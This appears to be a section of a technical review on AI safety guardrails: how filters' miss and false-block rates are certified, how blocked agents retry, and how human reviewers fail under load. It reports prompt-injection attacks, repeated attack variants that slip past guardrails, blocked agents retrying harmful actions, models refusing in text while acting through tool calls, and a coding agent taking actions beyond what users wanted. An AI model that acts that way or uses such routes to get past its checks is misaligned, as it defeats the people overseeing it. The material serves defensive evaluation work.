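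Between 64% and 76% of the decisions would need another check to reach a 10% error rate. An operator could not reliably choose the threshold for this in advance, because Faulkner and colleagues found the operating points using the test labels. The estimated probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.9 would not guarantee 90% accuracy.

Some services also don't let automated systems see the original text. For these, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each input with a noisy string of ones and zeros that preserves some of its meaning. This removed most of the benefit. At a 10% error rate, the system kept 14.4% of the decisions from one guardrail and less than 2% from the other two.

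When a guardrail has only two possible decisions, a second model that checks them is in effect classifying each input again. If it marks the decision to allow a prompt as wrong, it is classifying that prompt as harmful. GPT-5.4, used as the second model, judged 84% of the weakest guardrail's decisions correctly, so reversing every decision it marked as wrong would have raised that guardrail's accuracy from 58% to 84%. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every input might as well use it as the guardrail. The approach makes more sense when a cheap second model decides which cases to send to an expensive one.

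### Choosing an operating point without a score

Many operators use a general language model as a guardrail by giving it written instructions and asking for a one-word verdict. Some providers don't reveal the probability behind that word, so the operator has no score to set a threshold on. The operator can still change the instructions, but two sets of instructions have no natural order from lenient to strict.

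Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, treat each set of instructions as a possible operating point. The operator caps the share of attacks missed, and the method looks for instructions that meet the cap with 90% confidence while letting through as many harmless inputs as possible.

The simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate instructions from training data, then tests each one on separate data using the binomial test from Learn-then-Test. Because there are 20 tests, each allows only a 0.5% chance of wrongly certifying an instruction. The smaller prompt-injection dataset had 149 attacks for certification, so with a 10% cap on missed attacks, an instruction could miss at most five (3.4%) and still pass. CPS could not certify any instruction in four of twelve settings.

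The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions repeatedly. A language model revises each version using examples of harmless inputs that the version blocked, if it passed, or attacks that it missed, if it failed. Repeatedly testing on the same certification data would normally invalidate the guarantee, because later versions could adapt to those data. CRISP prevents this by revealing very little about each test. When the certification data support the bound computed from the training data, CRISP reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise it gives a rounded estimate, and the search stops when another estimate would weaken the guarantee.

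CRISP found certified instructions in all twelve settings. With GPT-5.4-mini as the guardrail, the results on new data were:

| Cap on missed attacks | Hidden instructions in documents: missed / harmless passed | Direct attacks by users: missed / harmless passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% / 78% | 4% / 94% |
| 20% | 14% / 85% | 5% / 99% |
| 30% | 18% / 89% | 9% / 100% |
| Original instructions, no cap | 38% / 93% | 35% / 97% |

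For attacks hidden in documents, lowering the cap from 30% to 10% meant wrongly blocking another 11% of harmless inputs. For direct attacks, CRISP's instructions with a 20% or 30% cap were both safer and more useful than the original ones.

The guarantee itself reduces usefulness to some extent, because the certified instructions were much safer than the cap required. Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail. Every certified set of instructions met its cap, but the average miss rate was 9% with a 20% cap and 15% with a 30% cap. These rates were about half of what the caps allowed, so more lenient instructions might have passed more harmless inputs. More certification data would reduce this loss.

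The search was short. In one run with a 20% cap, a single rewrite produced certifiable instructions, but they passed only 50% of harmless inputs. After ten rounds the instructions passed 83%, and another 30 rounds left that figure unchanged.

The certificate covers one attempt per attack. In a separate test, an attacker could send up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, and an attack succeeded if the guardrail allowed any variant. With instructions from GEPA, a method that optimises average accuracy, the guardrail let through 80% of the attacks. With CRISP's instructions and a 10% cap, it let through at most 7%, but the same CRISP instructions also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the main test.

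## When does a frontier measured on a test set predict what happens in use?

A frontier measured on a test set predicts a filter's miss rate and false-block rate in use if the new cases resemble the test cases and the filter's decisions don't affect which cases come next. To predict how many people the filter will wrongly stop, an operator also needs to know how common harmful cases are. If people review the rejected cases, the result also depends on how much time the reviewers have and how often they are right.

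### The best curve for a given amount of information

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives the best rule for choosing between two explanations of the same evidence, such as whether a case is harmful or harmless. The likelihood ratio of a score is the fraction of harmful cases with that score divided by the fraction of harmless cases with it. By the lemma, a filter achieves the lowest false-block rate for any limit on the miss rate by blocking the cases with the highest likelihood ratios.

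Suppose a filter gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

With a 10% limit on misses, the filter must block 90% of harmful cases. Blocking all the high scores catches 70% of harmful cases and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Catching each further percentage point of harmful cases means blocking another 0.6 points of harmless cases if the filter draws from the medium scores, or 16 points if it draws from the low scores. The filter should therefore also block a random four fifths of the medium scores, which brings the false-block rate to 17%. Any other rule that catches 90% would block more harmless cases, because it would have to replace some of these blocks with ones that catch fewer harmful cases per harmless case blocked.

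*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the lemma to guardrails for AI agents. For a fixed stream of cases, the ROC curve of the best test is the exact safety-utility frontier. A wrapper that uses only the three scores above can't beat it, however elaborate, because it can only assign each score a probability of blocking, and the lemma covers every such rule. However, a filter's measured curve is the limit only for rules that use nothing but its score. Another model that reads the same text may detect something the score leaves out.

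More information can lower the frontier at some operating points and not at others. Suppose the filter also learns whether a request comes from a known sender. Medium-scoring requests from unknown senders make up 20% of all harmful requests and 4% of all harmless ones. Blocking these along with the high-scoring requests catches the required 90% of harmful requests and reduces the false-block rate from 17% to 9%. If the filter is allowed to miss 30% of harmful requests, the extra information doesn't help, because the best rule still blocks only the high-scoring requests.

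A filter must also be able to use the information it receives. Ray gave three models 123 pairs of identical tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to other software. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from text the agent had read, which had no authority to give orders. A model given only the call could do no better than guess which version was unauthorised. Given the source of the instruction as well, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the rest, while one with 0.5 billion gave both versions the same score in every pair.

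### When a blocked agent tries again

An agent takes many steps, so a small miss rate per step adds up. If 10% of proposed actions are harmful, the filter misses 5% of those, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in 20 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)<sup>20</sup>, or 9.5%. This calculation fails when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next.

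Ray illustrates the problem with a two-step example. An agent proposes an action, which gets a high risk score 40% of the time and a low one otherwise. This first proposal is harmful 80% of the time if it scores high and 20% if it scores low. If the filter allows the action, the task ends. If it blocks the action, the agent makes one more proposal, which always gets a low score. The second proposal is harmful 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high and 2% if it scored low.

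Someone who tested the filter on first proposals alone would expect blocking high scores to reduce the chance of a harmful action from 44% to 12%. With retries, the chance falls only to 36%, because most retries after a blocked high score are harmful and all of them pass the filter.

The next table shows how many harmless proposals a filter must block per task, on average, to keep the chance of a harmful action at 5%:

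| Filter | Harmless proposals blocked per task |
|---|---|
| Best rule, as predicted from first proposals alone | 0.36 |
| Best rule that remembers what it blocked | 0.55 |
| Best rule using only the current score and step | 0.86 |
| Best rule using one threshold throughout | 1.14 |

The best rule always blocks a first attempt with a high score and the retry that follows it, even though the retry looks safe. It also blocks a first attempt with a low score in about 65% of tasks, chosen at random, but allows the retry. A filter without memory can't distinguish the two kinds of retry, so it has to block far more.

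Data from unfiltered runs cannot reveal this problem. Ray proves it with two hypothetical agents that behave identically until a filter blocks them. After a block, one stops safely, while the other may propose something harmful.

Ray also ran a real agent, built on a small language model, on 949 test episodes in which text returned by its tools contained malicious instructions. A second model scored each tool call, and a gate blocked the calls above a threshold:

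| Gate | Calls blocked | Episodes where the attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then reran 389 episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so new attacks cancelled out most of the benefit. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour, but some of them may be due to chance. Without any gate, 45 of the episodes ended in a successful attack in the first set of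 runs and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed without any blocking. Chance could therefore explain the 5 new attacks under the stricter gate, but it less easily explains the 22 under the lighter one.

There is clearer evidence that agents repeat themselves after a block. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked the actions of customer-service agents against formal rules instead of a risk score. One small model made 271 blocked calls across 141 different actions when the error message said only that the call had not gone through, and 144 across 104 when the message named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across all five models, the more detailed message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of blocks therefore depends partly on the wording of the error message, and a test on a fixed list of actions would not measure this effect.

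Repeated blocks can also use up the steps an agent needs to finish. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Ziegler (2026) made tool calls fail when a supervising program tightened its control, and the program then blocked attempts to retry them. The success rate fell from 83% to 33% as these failures became more frequent. It was 75% when the program loosened its control after causing failures. Because Ziegler imposed the failures, the experiment shows that such a spiral is possible but not how common it is.

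An operator can measure feedback by running the same tasks with and without the filter. The operator also needs to repeat the unfiltered runs to see how much outcomes vary by chance. In a related design, *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, tests the same guardrail on single fixed actions and inside running tasks, where a blocked agent gets up to two retries. If the guardrail does well on the fixed actions but badly on similar actions in running tasks, feedback is a likely cause.

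### When the cases are of a different kind

Even without feedback, a filter can have a different curve for each kind of harm. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", on two datasets. On 60 labelled tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On instructions from the agent benchmark used in the reruns, it caught 54% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocked 10% of the rest. Only 35 instructions were malicious, so the true catch rate could plausibly be between 38% and 70%.

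The false-block rates are almost the same, so a stricter setting doesn't fully explain the difference. Ray attributes it to Llama Guard having learned to recognise harmful content, which many violations by agents don't contain. For example, a request to transfer money reads the same whether or not the user authorised it.

A similar problem affects the refusals of the language model behind the filter. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. This still happened in 219 cases when the instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) likewise found that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. A frontier measured on chat prompts can therefore be far too optimistic for an agent.

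Synthetic test cases can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The real cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so they omit harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the true miss rate may be higher.

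An operator should label real cases and calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of harm, because one average over a mixed test set can hide a kind of harm that the filter hardly ever catches. The mix of cases can also change after the test, so the operator needs to keep labeling new ones.

### When harmful cases are rare

When harm is rare, most of a filter's blocks can be wrong even if its two measured rates are exactly right, as the earlier comparison of balanced and realistic traffic showed. For example, if 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones will block 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones.

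The best operating point also depends on the share of harmful cases, as in Tortorella's method. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, a filter should block when

likelihood ratio > (1 ÷ 10) × (harmless share ÷ harmful share).

On a balanced test set the cut-off is 0.1, so the three-score filter described earlier should block both high and medium scores. When only 1% of requests are harmful, the cut-off rises to 9.9 and the filter should block only high scores. If it still blocked medium scores too, then out of every 10,000 requests it would catch 25 more harmful ones but wrongly block 1,485 more harmless ones.

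An operator might try to work out the share of harmful requests from the block rate. In the example with the 95% catch rate, the filter blocks 5.9% of all requests, and the formula

harmful share = (block rate − false-block rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-block rate)

gives (5.9 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 1%. But if the false-block rate in use were really 5.5%, the same block rate would mean that only 0.45% of requests were harmful. This method is too sensitive to small errors when harm is rare.

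Labelling a random 100 blocked requests is more reliable, because it directly estimates the share of blocks that are correct. Finding misses takes much more work, because only 5 of the 9,410 requests the filter lets through are harmful. Reviewers would read about 1,900 passed requests for each miss they found. They can find more by oversampling requests that score just below the threshold, as long as the operator corrects for the oversampling when estimating the miss rate.

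### When reviewers run out of time

Chow's rule penalizes every rejection equally, but a reviewer's time becomes more valuable as work piles up. Checking all 590 requests that the filter flagged above would take almost 20 hours at two minutes each. Someone who reviews for six hours a day can check 180, so handling 10,000 requests a day requires at least four reviewers.

The amount of human review that false alarms create can determine which operating point is practical. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents has a fast first stage that flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that re-examines the flagged ones and lowers the rate to 0.4%. Among 10,000 harmless actions, people would have to check 850 after the first stage alone, which would take about 28 hours at two minutes each, compared with 40 after both stages. However, the second stage also raises the miss rate on real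 harmful actions from 6.6% to 17%.

On a large platform, people can check only a tiny fraction of cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer checked 500 posts a day for 20 days, they would cover 0.25% of the month's posts. A threshold that sends 1% of posts to review would therefore be unworkable, even if it performed well on a test set.

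Reviewers can also be overloaded on some days even when the average number of cases sent to them is within their capacity. A team that can review 600 cases a day will fall behind on a Monday with 900, even if the daily average is 500. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets a separate limit on each reviewer's cases for every period, such as a working day.

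Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how the best threshold depends on the queue. Let *M*(*b*) be the full cost of sending a case to review when *b* cases are already waiting, including the delay it causes, and let *c* be the cost of a wrong answer from the model. The system should ask for a review when

chance that the model is right < 1 − *M*(*b*) ÷ *c*.

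For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a review, and 0.01 for each round a case waits in the queue. The reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a case in each round. A new case then waits 2*b* + 1 rounds on average, so *M*(*b*) is 0.1 + 0.01 × (2*b* + 1) if nothing else joins the queue.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of sending one more | Send to review if the model's chance of being right is below |
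|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 9% |
| Queue full | – | Never |

If more cases join the queue, each review delays them too, and the cut-offs fall further. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth reviewing when few cases are waiting, but not when there are ten. A system with one fixed threshold would send it for review regardless of the queue. In tests on medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers always finished before the next question arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower.

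These formulas describe systems that can fall back on the model's answer. When its queue is full, a safety filter has to allow the case, block it or make the user wait, and each choice changes the frontier. Operators should log queue length and waiting time each hour, then replay the real arrival times with each candidate threshold. A threshold that often fills the queue in the replay will not have the miss and false-block rates measured on the test set.

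### When reviewers make mistakes

Simulations of abstention usually assume that people decide rejected cases as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. The AI scored each cause separately. For one group, it hid all of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and told the clinicians it was deferring to them.

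The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide its prediction:

| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The rate of missed treatments was 42%, whereas a simulation based on clinicians working alone would have predicted 31%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Tiredness could also have contributed, because everyone did the cases without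 AI first.

What people are told when the AI defers matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people judging wildlife-conservation data did much better when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The AI in that experiment either gave its whole answer or withheld it, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions and not others.

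Reviewers who approve harmless requests all day may stop checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the actions for which its coding agent asks permission. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also had to approve routine actions, and people who see only flagged cases might stay more alert.

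Even so, reviewers who made errors at these rates would let through many of the harmful requests that a filter flags. Of the 95 that the filter in the earlier example flags, reviewers as inattentive as these testers would stop about 13, and reviewers who missed 42%, as the clinicians did, would stop about 55. The system as a whole would therefore stop only 13% or 55% of harmful requests, even though the filter catches 95%.

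An operator can measure reviewers' accuracy by planting cases with known answers in the review queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. The planted cases should include harmless ones, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. Spreading them across each shift also shows whether accuracy falls as reviewers tire or the queue grows.
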